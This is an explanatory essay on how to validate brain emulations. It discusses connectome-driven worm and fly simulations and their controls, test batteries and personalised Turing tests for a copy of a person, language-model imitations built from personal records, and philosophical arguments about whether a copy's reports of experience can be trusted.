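The worm model had 302 neurons. The team set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from the transmitter, and did not train any connections within the worm network. The fly body had 148 sensors that measured the position and movement of its legs and body. Each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons received a random mixture of these signals, regardless of what that neuron senses in a real worm.

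A second network, the decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators, which act as muscles for the six legs. The team trained only this decoder. They used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a program to raise its score, and the score here depended on how closely the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies.

The resulting creature walked with lifelike joint movements and coordination between its legs. Signals from the stepping legs drove the worm's neurons in a regular cycle, so the neurons' activity contained information about the legs' positions in scrambled form. The decoder could learn to use that information to compute the next movement itself.

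The result can be put in terms of odds. Seeing a virtual animal walk should change someone's confidence in its brain model by this rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{walks} \mid \text{right brain})}{P(\text{walks} \mid \text{wrong brain})}$$

How strongly good walking supports a brain model depends on how often wrong models also produce it. Suppose a simulated fly with the right brain model walks well 95% of the time. If flies with wrong models walk well 90% of the time, seeing a fly walk well raises the odds that its model is right by only about 6%. If they walk well only 5% of the time, the same observation multiplies those odds by 19.

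The sphinx doesn't reproduce Eon's method exactly. Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand, although The Transmitter reports that it used reinforcement learning to join the parts. By Eon's account, its controllers could already produce walking before anyone connected a brain, whereas the sphinx's decoder learned to do so during training. In both cases, a viewer could credit the brain model with the skill of the added parts. The sphinx team had a prior connection to Eon, which had approached Brunton and a colleague about a collaboration that never happened.

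Public reviewers found gaps in the paper's argument. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but they didn't test one. One reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. That might not work for a task such as navigating by sight. Another reviewer asked how the team would have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain with properly connected senses.

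### The control that was missing

Eon could have tested its brain model by connecting a random network to the same body and checking whether the body behaved the same way, as Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might produce a walking fly in Eon's set-up, and that without details nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network.

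If the fly performs worse with a shuffled connectome, the wiring matters to that particular system. The task may still be too easy to require a brain, which is the case if a script performs just as well as the real connectome. Eon's fly might pass the shuffling test but fail the script test. With shuffled connection strengths, it would probably walk to the banana and then fail to eat, because sugar would no longer activate the feeding neuron. A script would make the fly both walk to the banana and eat.

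For the comparison to be fair, each wrong brain also needs its own decoder, trained for just as long as the right one's. A decoder trained on one network will probably fail on another simply because it wasn't trained on that network's signals. Anyone who sets the links by hand should spend as much effort adjusting them for the wrong brains as for the right one. This matters for models such as the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the connectome into the controller.

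### Rhythm in the wrong wiring

Rhythm turned out to be a weak test, as suspected. In September, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, modelled the leg circuits of two male flies, using a map of one fly's complete nervous system and a map of the other's nerve cord. They compared each model with 30 rewired networks, some of which kept much of the original structure, such as the number of connections each neuron has. They tried the same 132 settings on every network and used the best for each, so tuning gave the real wiring no advantage.

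Many of the wrong networks produced a rhythm. In one fly, 9 of the 30 were at least as rhythmic as the real wiring, and in the other 14 were. But walking also requires muscles that bend a joint to take turns with those that straighten it. The team scored this over 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups:

$$S = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{p=1}^{20} -\rho_p$$

Here $\rho_p$ is the correlation between the activity of the two groups in a pair, and a pair that is barely active counts as zero. The score is positive when opposing muscles alternate and negative when they contract together. For the fly with the complete map, the real wiring scored 0.31 and the best of the 30 rewired networks scored 0.14. For the other fly, the scores were 0.17 and 0.08.

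To find the cause, the team then moved about a quarter of the input to the first fly's motor neurons from one muscle group to its opponent, while keeping each neuron's total input nearly the same. The score fell to about −0.08. Similar exchanges within a muscle group left almost 90% of the original score. The second fly's score also fell below zero, though that experiment missed some of the criteria set in advance. The study shows which feature of walking a tester should look at, but not that the real wiring could make a fly walk, because the circuits had no body.

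### One number from the brain

In October, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) seemed to supply the missing control for a whole fly. It used a map of 172,433 cells in a female's brain and nerve cord and kept the settings from Shiu's model. The team put the resulting model in the NeuroMechFly body and had 20 virtual flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, search nine arenas for 32 sources of odour.

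| Brain | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron's connection counts and signs kept | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 11% |
| No brain, random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The drop from 95% to 18% is weaker evidence than it seems that the real wiring finds the odour, because a hand-written rule calculates the turns. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right to calculate a turn, then multiplies the turn by one number from the network, called the valence. The valence measures how strongly the mushroom body's output favours approach over avoidance. It averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the rewired network.

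In a smaller arena with three odour sources, Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence at 1.44, regardless of the network's activity. The average number of sources found by the rewired flies rose from 0.10 to 2.55. The flies without a mushroom body, which had found none, now found all three. A constant valence could therefore produce most of the navigation that the real wiring had produced. The rewired flies might also have done much better if the rule had only amplified their weak signal. The team acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

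The brain's internal activity was also wrong. Any odour activated about two thirds of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5–10% in a living fly. Once these cells started firing, most of them continued without any odour. A tester who watched only the fly's path would have given this brain a nearly perfect score. This supports the argument Carboncopies had made in March that an emulation should be scored on matching the activity inside a living brain, not on reaching the food.

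Other parts of the study depend less on the hand-written rule. The team wrote down what would count as success and then, without using the body, tested 15 pathways with known roles. Seven met the criteria and stopped working when rewired, including the pathways through which sugar promotes feeding and bitter tastes suppress it.

### Running the male fly's nervous system

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) simulated the complete nervous systems of a male and a female fly in virtual bodies. Unlike Eon's model, both included the nerve cord. Sugar made the proboscis extend in every run, and in both flies the leg circuits resisted when something pushed a joint. But neither fly could stand up or walk on six legs. The male's leg circuits didn't produce a reliable rhythm with spiking neurons, although they did when Muñoz Arias used smoother equations for the same wiring.

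To make the flies walk, he added a ready-made NeuroMechFly controller driven by descending neurons, much as Eon had. The fly with the male's wiring walked at 14 millimetres a second with one type of virtual actuator and 5 with another, so its speed depended mostly on the body. He also rebuilt a published odour-navigation system of the kind Minnick and colleagues describe, and found that its apparent dependence on the wiring came from the hand-written rule.

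His controls shuffled the wiring in several ways, to find out how much of it each behaviour needs. This is what happened to the male's main feeding neuron when sugar touched the mouthparts:

| Wiring | Spikes per second |
|---|---|
| Real | 51 |
| Targets shuffled across the whole nervous system | 0 |
| Targets shuffled within broad classes of neuron | 0 |
| Targets shuffled within each cell type | 51–54 |
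| Same connections, with their synapse counts shuffled | 0–4 |

Feeding therefore depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, but hardly at all on which individual cells within a type are partners. The male's escape response depended on even less of the wiring detail. An approaching dark disc triggered the take-off signal in all 20 runs with the real wiring, and in every run after shuffling partners within cell types or shuffling synapse counts. A video of that escape would look like a success for the connectome but would not be evidence that its finer details were right.

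Each type of shuffle usually had only five versions, which limits what the comparisons can prove. If the real wiring were no different from $n$ shuffled ones, it would still score highest or lowest of them all with probability

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

With five shuffles, that probability is one in three. Reducing it to one in twenty would take 39 shuffles. Muñoz Arias therefore treats a single result of this kind as only an indication and looks for agreement between tests.

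Some differences between the two flies also came from gaps in the data. The male turned to follow a striped drum in both directions, but the female followed it only to the right because much of her left eye and the brain area behind it had not been labelled by cell type. Someone comparing the models could have mistaken this for a difference between two individuals.

The feeding result matters for copies of people because, if shuffling partners within a cell type doesn't change a behaviour, that behaviour can't show whether a copy has one individual's exact wiring or wiring typical of the species. A copy of the woman would need a stricter control. The laboratory could put another person's connectome into the same system and adjust it with equal care, while keeping her voice, her virtual body and any software trained on her letters. If her brother still recognised the copy as his sister, his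 recognition would have to come from something other than her brain, such as the voice or the software.

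## Testing the copy's behaviour against the person's

If a woman's brother recognises her in the copy, that is some evidence that it behaves as she would, but he knew her mainly as a sister, and a familiar voice can sway him. A laboratory can learn more by giving the copy tests that the woman took while she was alive. The laboratory has to plan these tests before the scan, because the scan destroys her brain.

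### Testing the woman before the scan

Psychologists have already developed most of the necessary tests. Linssen and Koene propose combining many of them into a battery, such as this one:

| What it covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter a set number of places back |
| Visual memory | Pick out an abstract figure after a delay |
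| Executive function (planning and self-control) | Sort cards by a rule that changes without warning |
| Attention | Name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in green |
| Language | Retell a story or describe a picture |
| Motor skill | Put pegs in a board, type or play an instrument |
| Personal memory | Recall particular events from her life |
| Expertise | Solve problems from her own profession |

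The woman should take the battery at least twice, some weeks apart, to measure her self-consistency. The second test should use different questions of equal difficulty. If she lives another ten years, the results will describe her as she was a decade earlier, so a careful laboratory would repeat the tests every year or two.

Questions about private memories need the most preparation. The woman might record that in Lisbon she once locked herself out and spent the night on a neighbour's sofa. This makes a good question only if the copy couldn't have got the answer from anywhere but the scanned memory. Testers can check by asking her brother and a language model trained on all her letters and messages. If either gets it right, a correct answer from the copy doesn't show that the scan captured the memory. Testers should also score the copy against the woman's account, even if the neighbour remembers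 the night differently.

Someone independent should then seal the person's test results so that the copy's builders can't see them. Otherwise, the builders might adjust the copy until it passed, and a copy tuned to give her answers to 500 questions might not resemble her in any other way. If the builders need some of her results for tuning, testers should score the copy only on the rest.

Linssen and Koene see a case for testing the copy right after it starts running. They expect the loss of a biological body to change the copy's personality, needs and goals, so an early test better isolates the effects of the scan and the model.

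### Scoring the copy against her profile

A high score is not the aim. If the woman had dyslexia, Linssen and Koene expect her copy to have it too, so a copy that reads fluently has got something wrong. To decide whether a difference is too large to be chance, testers can use a standard formula for comparing two scores on the same test:

$$z = \frac{x_{\text{copy}} - x_{\text{original}}}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

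Here $s$ is how widely scores vary in the population, and $r$ is the test's reliability, meaning the correlation between people's first and second scores. Suppose a reading test has an average score of 100, with $s = 15$ and $r = 0.9$. The denominator is then about 6.7 points. If the woman scored 78 and her copy scores 86, $z$ is 1.2, which is well within ordinary variation. If the copy scores 100, $z$ is 3.3, so the copy almost certainly doesn't match her reading ability, even though it reads as well as the average person.

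If testers reject any score with $z$ beyond about 2 in either direction, even a perfect copy will fail roughly two tests out of 40 by chance. Two failures on unrelated tests are therefore weak evidence against the copy, but two failures on tests of the same kind of memory are worth investigating.

Some scores need adjusting first. A computer may run the copy faster or slower than real time, so testers should measure its reactions in simulated time. Scores for motor skill depend on the virtual body as well as the brain, and the worm's nervous system that "walked" in a fly's body shows how much a body can contribute. People usually do better on a test they have taken before, so the copy of a woman who practised should benefit as she did. If it performs like a beginner, the scan may have missed what she learned in her last few weeks.

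Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. There is no agreement on which tests it must include or what scores would be good enough. Standard tests also measure everyone on the same few scales, so among millions of people, many will have scores close to the woman's. Her friends and family know things about her that no standard test covers.

### Asking the people who knew her

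In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players, one of whom is pretending to be the other. Turing proposed having a machine play the pretender. In a personalised version, the judges know a particular individual and try to tell that person from an imitator.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study of this kind. The team first measured how well people can tell a friend from another person posing as that friend. They recruited ten groups of three friends, mostly students. In each round, one friend acted as judge and chatted for up to ten minutes with the other two, one of whom was pretending to be the other. The judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing. Judges who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average, so her brother's certainty would be weak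 evidence.

The team then built an imitation of the lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that was out of date by the time the study appeared. Before each reply, the program searched an archive of 434,085 messages that he had sent or received over a decade and gave the model the 50 most relevant excerpts. The model also received his personality scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends and colleagues, acting as judges, chose him over the program in 13 of 20 rounds. When the program competed against one of his friends instead, they chose the program in 7 of 10.

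Twenty rounds are too few to tell whether this was a near pass. If judges chose correctly in 13 of 20, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so they might have been guessing or might usually have known the answer. An experiment would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing judges who are right 65% of the time from judges who are guessing.

The rules also helped the imitators, because players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking unrelated personal questions. This kept the game from becoming trivial, but it excluded the questions about private memories that would be most useful for testing a brain copy. Many of the students passed as their friends under these rules without any access to their friends' brains, so a copy that passed would have done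 no more than they did.

A better test would allow any question and use judges with different kinds of knowledge. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Individual Turing Test* that the choice of judges matters. They built several imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of his or her private messages, then mixed the volunteer's real answers to 60 questions with machine-written ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years most often picked the real answer as the most plausible. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, tended to prefer the machine's answers. The language model was small, so newer ones might fool the friends too.

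Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, suggests a score that takes the judge into account. If a judge picks the real person in a fraction $a$ of two-way choices, then

$$\text{advantage} = |2a - 1|, \qquad \text{indiscernibility} = 1 - \text{advantage}$$

In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the author's friends had an advantage of 0.30. Brunet recommends distinguishing the average judge from the best one, because a copy might fool most of the woman's colleagues but never her brother. The best of many judges will look skilled partly by luck, so testers should give that judge a second round before believing the result.

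Judges may also look at the wrong things. The students relied mostly on word choice, typing habits, and signs of sociability or diligence, and rarely on values or preferences. Brunet cites a study of 248 people caring for patients with degenerative brain diseases, in which loss of moral character made patients seem like different people more than loss of memory did. If the same holds for copies, the woman's brother might still recognise his sister in a copy that had forgotten Lisbon but not in one that had become cruel, and a ten-minute chat about an elephant might not reveal the cruelty.

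A destructive scan also creates a practical difficulty, because the woman can't be the other player afterwards. Testers would need to record her in advance, talking with friends about many subjects, and then have the copy take part in similar conversations with different people. Judges could compare the transcripts, but they couldn't ask the woman follow-up questions.

### Imitations from records

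The Terasem Movement, founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, has long proposed copying people without scanning their brains. People would store their writing, photographs, videos and questionnaire answers in a "mindfile", which future software would turn into a "mindclone". Linssen and Koene treat such a program as a statistical model, which a brain emulation is meant to go beyond. Researchers have since built simpler versions, and their scores show how much of a behavioural test a program can pass using only a person's records.

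In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers from the model to each without choosing the best. They expected experts on Dennett's work to pick his answer from the five 80% of the time. The 25 experts did so 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If each expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed, they recognised it about 39% of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

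Dennett had published a great deal, but later imitations used the private messages of ordinary people. *IMPersona* (2025) tested imitations on people who knew the person being imitated. A language model given only instructions passed as that person 25% of the time. A model trained on the person's messages and able to look up past events passed up to 44% of the time.

The largest body of evidence comes from questionnaires. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. Participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated some of them two weeks later. In a revision published in November 2026, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. They also trained a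 smaller model on the interviews, surveys and answers of other participants. The normalised score and the share of the gap closed are calculated here from the team's figures, with a prediction from demographics alone in place of a similar stranger.

| What the prediction used | Matches the person's answers | Normalised score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0% |
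| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 47% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Interview and surveys, smaller trained model | 75.2% | 0.95 | 77% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

An often-quoted figure of 85% comes from the 2024 version and is a normalised score, not the share of answers that matched. Going by the new scores, if the woman's copy had a normalised score of 0.92 on such a survey, it would have done no better than a language model that had read an interview with her and some of her survey answers, so the scan might have contributed nothing to the result.

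Part of the imitation's success comes from questions that overlap with the interviews. Park and colleagues removed duplicates, but they estimate that the interviews still state the answer to about one scored question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the team deleted 80% of each transcript at random, so the interviews contained more than the model needed.

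Predictions were much less accurate on topics further from the original records. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. Language models given those answers had earlier predicted the same people's other answers 88% as accurately as the people repeated their own. Peng's team then invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job.

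| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Accuracy here measures how close an answer is to the person's on the scale, so even random answers score fairly well. The correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would score higher than others, and it was weak even with 500 answers. The twins also differed from one another less than people do, relied on stereotypes and made overly rational choices.

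The two sets of results are compatible. Park's team used a newer model and richer records, and tested mostly attitudes that an interview or survey might touch on, while Peng's team chose new topics. The imitations made by Park's team also did badly at predicting participants' choices in games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. So a program can predict well what someone will say about fairness and still predict poorly how that person will divide real money.

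As a control, a laboratory could build the best possible imitation of the woman from everything she left behind and give it the same tests as the copy. Only the tests on which the copy did better would provide evidence that the scan captured something. As imitations improve, fewer behavioural tests will provide such evidence, and memories that she never wrote down or told anyone will matter more.

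### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the copy takes 300 tests and fails none. A failure here means a response that the woman wouldn't have given on any day, and not merely one that differs from what she said once. If the copy's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean record is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

A copy that fails 1% of the time has only a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If the copy passes all 300, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 1% of the time. More generally, $n$ tests without a failure put the rate below about $3/n$ at the same confidence level. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The copy could take that many tests quickly, but the person would have had to take them too, which would have taken 500 hours at one minute each.

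The bound assumes the tests are independent. If 100 of the 300 questions are about money, one fault could affect them all, so they provide less evidence than 100 questions on separate subjects would. The bound also assumes testers chose the copy before seeing its results. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of the copy, each of which fails 1% of questions, and sells whichever passes. If their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes all 300 questions by luck. This is another reason to seal her results and to use each sealed set only once.

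Above all, the tests must resemble the situations in which people will rely on the copy. A copy might behave perfectly except in emergencies, when it always does something the woman would never have done. If emergencies make up one in 1,000 of the situations that testers sample from, there is a 74% chance that 300 random tests will include none. The copy will probably pass, and testers will correctly conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time, even though it fails in every emergency. The digital twins had a milder form of this problem when they went from familiar questions to new ones.

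### Trust from samples and trust from mechanism

Suppose years later the woman's brother is in a coma, and doctors ask the copy whether to continue treatment. She never faced such a choice, so the sealed results contain nothing like it. Testers could put the copy through a simulation of the emergency hundreds of times to learn how consistent its decisions are, but they still wouldn't know what she would have decided.

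Right answers in the past alone give people little reason to trust the copy here. An imitation with the same record might have learned what people of her age and background usually say about treatment, and nobody could tell this from its earlier answers.

A better reason for trust would be a functional match, meaning that the copy agrees with the original in its internal causes as well as its outputs, at a stated level of detail. Linssen and Koene compare two ways of forecasting the weather, one using statistics from previous days and the other simulating the currents of the atmosphere. Both might be right about an ordinary day, but Linssen and Koene would expect the simulation to do better in conditions that were not used to tune it. Likewise, if the circuits the woman used to weigh loyalty against suffering in everyday choices are present and working in the copy, they should also be at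 work when it decides about her brother.

The argument has a gap, because testers also establish a functional match from samples. They might switch some circuits on and off while she is alive, and check that the model responds as she did. These tests sample mechanisms instead of situations, so the result extends to a new situation only if the same mechanisms operate there in much the same way. Extreme fear or grief may change the brain's chemistry more than any test did. Testers could check for this by simulating the emergency and counting how many of the model's neurons leave the range of activity in which they were compared with real ones. If many do, the match gives little assurance about that decision.

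Behavioural tests are still needed when the circuits match, because the woman's friends might notice a change in personality that tests of individual circuits missed. For a binding and irreversible choice, it would be reasonable to require both kinds of evidence, and to follow her written instructions first if she left any.

### Why a faithful copy may act differently

A perfectly accurate copy could still behave differently from the woman, because its situation is different. For one thing, it knows that it is a copy. If it believes its operators can restore it from a backup after any disaster, it may take risks she would have refused. She might have taken the same risks if she had believed she couldn't die, so this difference would not be a fault in the copy.

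Brunet has a related conjecture about copies that their operators can save and reset. A person's caution, commitments and grudges come partly from living with consequences that nobody can undo. A copy that knows its mistakes are reversible, and acts on that knowledge, should gradually stop behaving like someone whose mistakes are permanent. Close friends would notice the change over months, but strangers would miss it in a short chat. The conjecture would fail if a copy could easily fake the signs of having something to lose.

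The copy's body and incentives also differ from the woman's. It may not get hungry or tired, and it may depend on a company to keep it running. If that company asks whether it is satisfied with the service, it may answer politely because of that dependence rather than because the woman was polite. Testers can reduce this problem by asking her, before the scan, how she thinks she would behave as a copy in specific situations. People are often wrong about how they would react, but her answers would at least show which changes she expected.

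As time passes, the copy also learns things that the woman never knew. She would have changed too if she had lived, so her answers from before the scan become a poorer standard every month. Brunet argues that the standard must be what she might have done given the same history and circumstances. Matching her general habits isn't enough, because two people may agree to lend money equally often even though one lends mostly to family and the other mostly to strangers.

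Some changes would be real defects that take time to appear. A brain's plasticity is its ability to change its own connections, and programmers have to write rules for it. Suppose the copy's rule makes certain synapses 0.1% too strong each day and nothing corrects the error. After a week they are only 0.7% too strong, but after 180 days they are

$$1.001^{180} - 1 \approx 20\%$$

too strong. A test on the first day can't detect this, however thorough it is. Linssen and Koene also warn that running a model for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it. A copy might likewise remember its old life perfectly but lose everything it learns within a few days.

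So the early test that Linssen and Koene favour can't be the only one. Testers should repeat the battery after a week, a month, six months and a year, with new questions each time. Even for imitations built from a person's records, Brunet knew of no published study as of July 2026 in which judges had dealt with one for weeks or months to see when they would detect it.

### Telling a changed situation from a defect

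If the copy seems more irritable after six months, testers need to know whether something is wrong with the model or whether living as a copy has made it irritable. To investigate, they can start several more copies from the same scan, called sister copies here, and change one thing at a time, which they couldn't do with a living person.

| Comparison | What differs | What a lasting difference suggests |
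|---|---|---|
| One group believes it can be reset, the other doesn't | Belief | The situation affects behaviour |
| Each group has a different virtual body | Body | The situation affects behaviour |
| Each group runs with different time steps or learning rules | Model | At least one version of the model has a defect |
| The copy after six months, and its saved first-day state restarted | Six months of running | Learning, or a defect that builds up |

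Brunet proposes an extended version of the first comparison. Half the copies would believe that their operators can reset them, and half would not. Within each half, the operators would secretly undo the consequences of events for only some of the copies. Brunet predicts that caution and commitment will depend on what a copy believes and what it still has at stake, not on what its operators can secretly do. The experiment requires deceiving some of the copies, so the woman would have to agree to it before the scan.

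To compare models, Linssen and Koene suggest running versions with different settings, such as time step or numerical precision. If the irritability disappears when the time step is halved, a computational error was causing it. If it remains in every version, the cause may be the copy's situation or a fault that all the versions share.

The last comparison in the table doesn't distinguish ordinary learning from faulty plasticity, but testers could do so by giving ten sister copies very different lives for six months. If some become more irritable and others calmer, in ways that fit what happened to each, they are probably learning as people do. If all ten become more irritable, their separate experiences are an unlikely explanation, and testers should look for something the copies have in common, such as the learning rule or the knowledge that they are copies. The first comparison can test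 the effect of that knowledge.

These experiments need more copies than one might expect, because sister copies differ by chance. If one copy is irritable and another is calm, that alone doesn't show what caused the difference. If chance differences are typically as large as the effect being tested for, testers need about 16 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If running copies have experience, some of the 32 copies in a single comparison might suffer because of the defect under study.

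Comparing sister copies also can't reveal a fault that they all inherited. If the scan or every version of the learning rule contains the same mistake, the copies may agree with one another and all be wrong about the woman. Testers can look for such a fault by comparing how she and the copies learn. Before the scan, she could memorise lists of word pairs and take tests on them after an hour, a week and three months. Each copy would then learn new lists of the same difficulty and take tests at the same intervals. If every copy forgot its lists twice as fast as she forgot hers, their agreement with one another would not show that they learned as she did.

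## What the copy's own reports can show

Once the copy is running, anyone can ask it how it feels. It may say that it is awake, that its left knee hurts and that it feels like itself. The woman's brother used to believe her when she said such things. To decide whether to believe the copy, he has to know what justified him in believing her.

### Why he believed his sister

People sometimes know their own mental states directly but never know anyone else's that way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*. This is the problem of other minds. The traditional solution, which John Stuart Mill formulated, is an analogy with oneself. When a man burns his hand, he feels pain and swears. He has never felt his sister's pain, but she has a similar body and also swears when she burns her hand, so he can infer that she probably feels pain too.

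The usual objection is that he is generalising from one case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* gives the example of someone who sees a box of tissues on the front seat of one car and concludes that the 200 similar cars on the freeway all have one. Many philosophers therefore prefer an inference to the best explanation. His sister swears, pulls her hand away, asks for ice and avoids the stove for a week, and pain is the best explanation he can think of.

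Much of the analogy also applies to the copy. It has her words, memories and habits of reacting, and if it is a functional match, it also has the organisation of neurons that produced them. That organisation could be closer to hers than another person's would be. If the brother had his own brain scanned, the connections in that copy would resemble his far more than his sister's did. But the copy has no living cells, no body that can be injured, and no history of birth and growth. He shared all of these with his sister, so he did not need to know which of them experience depends on until he had to judge the copy.

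The inference to the best explanation also gets harder, because pain is no longer the only serious explanation for what the copy says. The copy may have learned to talk about pain from people's writing, it may be faulty and have said something sensible by chance, or its inner workings may match the original person's without producing any experience.

### What a report is worth in three cases

The odds rule that applied to the walking fly also applies to a copy that talks. Each report multiplies the odds that the copy has experience by a likelihood ratio:

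$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{experience})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{no experience})}$$

The numbers in the following cases are invented.

Suppose a program trained to imitate how people talk about their feelings says that its knee aches in wet weather. If it had experience, it might say this 98% of the time. If it had none, it might still say it 96% of the time, because the text it learned from includes people complaining about their knees. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the program had experience should therefore raise that estimate to only about 10.2%. In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a similar program, an AI fed the conversations of a thousand amateurs discussing consciousness, and called the result "a recorded imitation of someone else talking".

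Suppose a copy is built only from a scan, and nobody has trained it on text or told it what to say. When switched on, it complains about the woman's left knee and adds that stairs make it worse. A functional match might do this 80% of the time. A badly faulty copy would be more likely to produce seizures, silence or nonsense, and might say this 2% of the time. Hearing this complaint therefore multiplies the odds of a match by 40. If the operators had thought a match 20% likely, they should now think it 91% likely.

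This report is strong evidence that the copy works, but the fact that it is about pain adds little. Correct instructions for changing a tap washer would have been about as convincing, because a badly faulty copy would be just as unlikely to produce them. The report is much weaker evidence against a small fault. A copy with normal speech but damaged pain circuits might still complain about the knee 60% of the time, out of habit. If that were the only alternative to a match, the report would raise the chance of a match only from 20% to 25%. And if the company had added a language model trained on the woman's letters to make the copy more fluent, the operators might again be hearing an imitation of her.

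The last comparison is between a faithful copy that has experience and a functional match that has none. Both have the same inner workings at the level that produces speech, so both complain about the knee 80% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Someone who thought experience 30% likely in a functional match should still put it at 30% after a thousand detailed and moving reports.

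The philosopher David Chalmers, who made the idea of beings without experience famous, writes in *zombies on the web* that the last of these copies, a functional duplicate without experience, could not actually exist. For him, that alternative therefore starts with almost no probability. He did not base this view on reports, and no report could have led him to it.

### The factor that reports can move

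The same point is easier to see if the probability is split in two:

$$P(\text{match and experience}) = P(\text{functional match}) \times P(\text{experience} \mid \text{functional match})$$

The product leaves out the chance that a copy has some experience even if it doesn't match the woman, so it is a minimum for the probability that the copy feels anything at all.

In the case of the copy built from a scan, the report raised the first factor from 20% to 91%. This is how it would affect three people who disagree about the second factor:

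| Chance of experience, given a match | Before the report | After the report | If the match were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 10% |

All three heard the same words and reasoned correctly, but they now disagree more than before. More reports would bring each of them closer to the figure in the last column, but never beyond it. Changing the second factor requires an argument about what experience depends on.

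### The argument from causes

One such argument starts from the causes of what people say. In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a person but without experience. Yudkowsky considers a philosopher typing the word "zombie". The parts of the brain where the philosopher was thinking about consciousness send signals to the motor cortex, which makes the muscles contract and the fingers move. The philosopher's zombie twin types the same word because of the same chain of causes. So if zombies are possible, experience has no part in explaining why anyone talks about it.

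Yudkowsky finds this unbelievable. People can attend to their own awareness and then say that they are aware, which suggests the awareness helped cause the words. If that is true of the woman, and the copy's words have the same causes as hers, it is hard to see why she would have experience and the copy would not.

However, a zombie has the same atoms as the person, and a computer doesn't. A commenter in the online discussion *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* tries to address this difference. Builders who set out to make something that talks as if it were conscious might succeed by a method quite unlike the brain's. But if they only try to make each simulated synapse behave like a real one, and the finished copy then starts talking about its experience, the commenter thinks it would be an extraordinary accident for this talk to have an entirely different cause from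 ours. The commenter would therefore stop worrying about alternative explanations if the small parts behaved like biological ones to the limits of detection, and the copy talked normally and noticed no difference in itself.

Another commenter asked why synapses should be the right level to match, since experience might depend on something finer. A further reply is that matching the synapses guarantees only that the same pattern of signals causes the words. Experience may also depend on what carries the signals. The original commenter argues well that the copy's talk wouldn't be a coincidence, but that mostly supports the first factor.

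*The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) offers a version that bears on the second. The "meta-problem" is to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain. Saying so is behaviour, so scientists should be able to explain it by finding the brain mechanism that produces it. Chalmers argues that whatever gives rise to consciousness should play a central role in that explanation. Otherwise, people's judgements about their own experience would have little to do with the experience.

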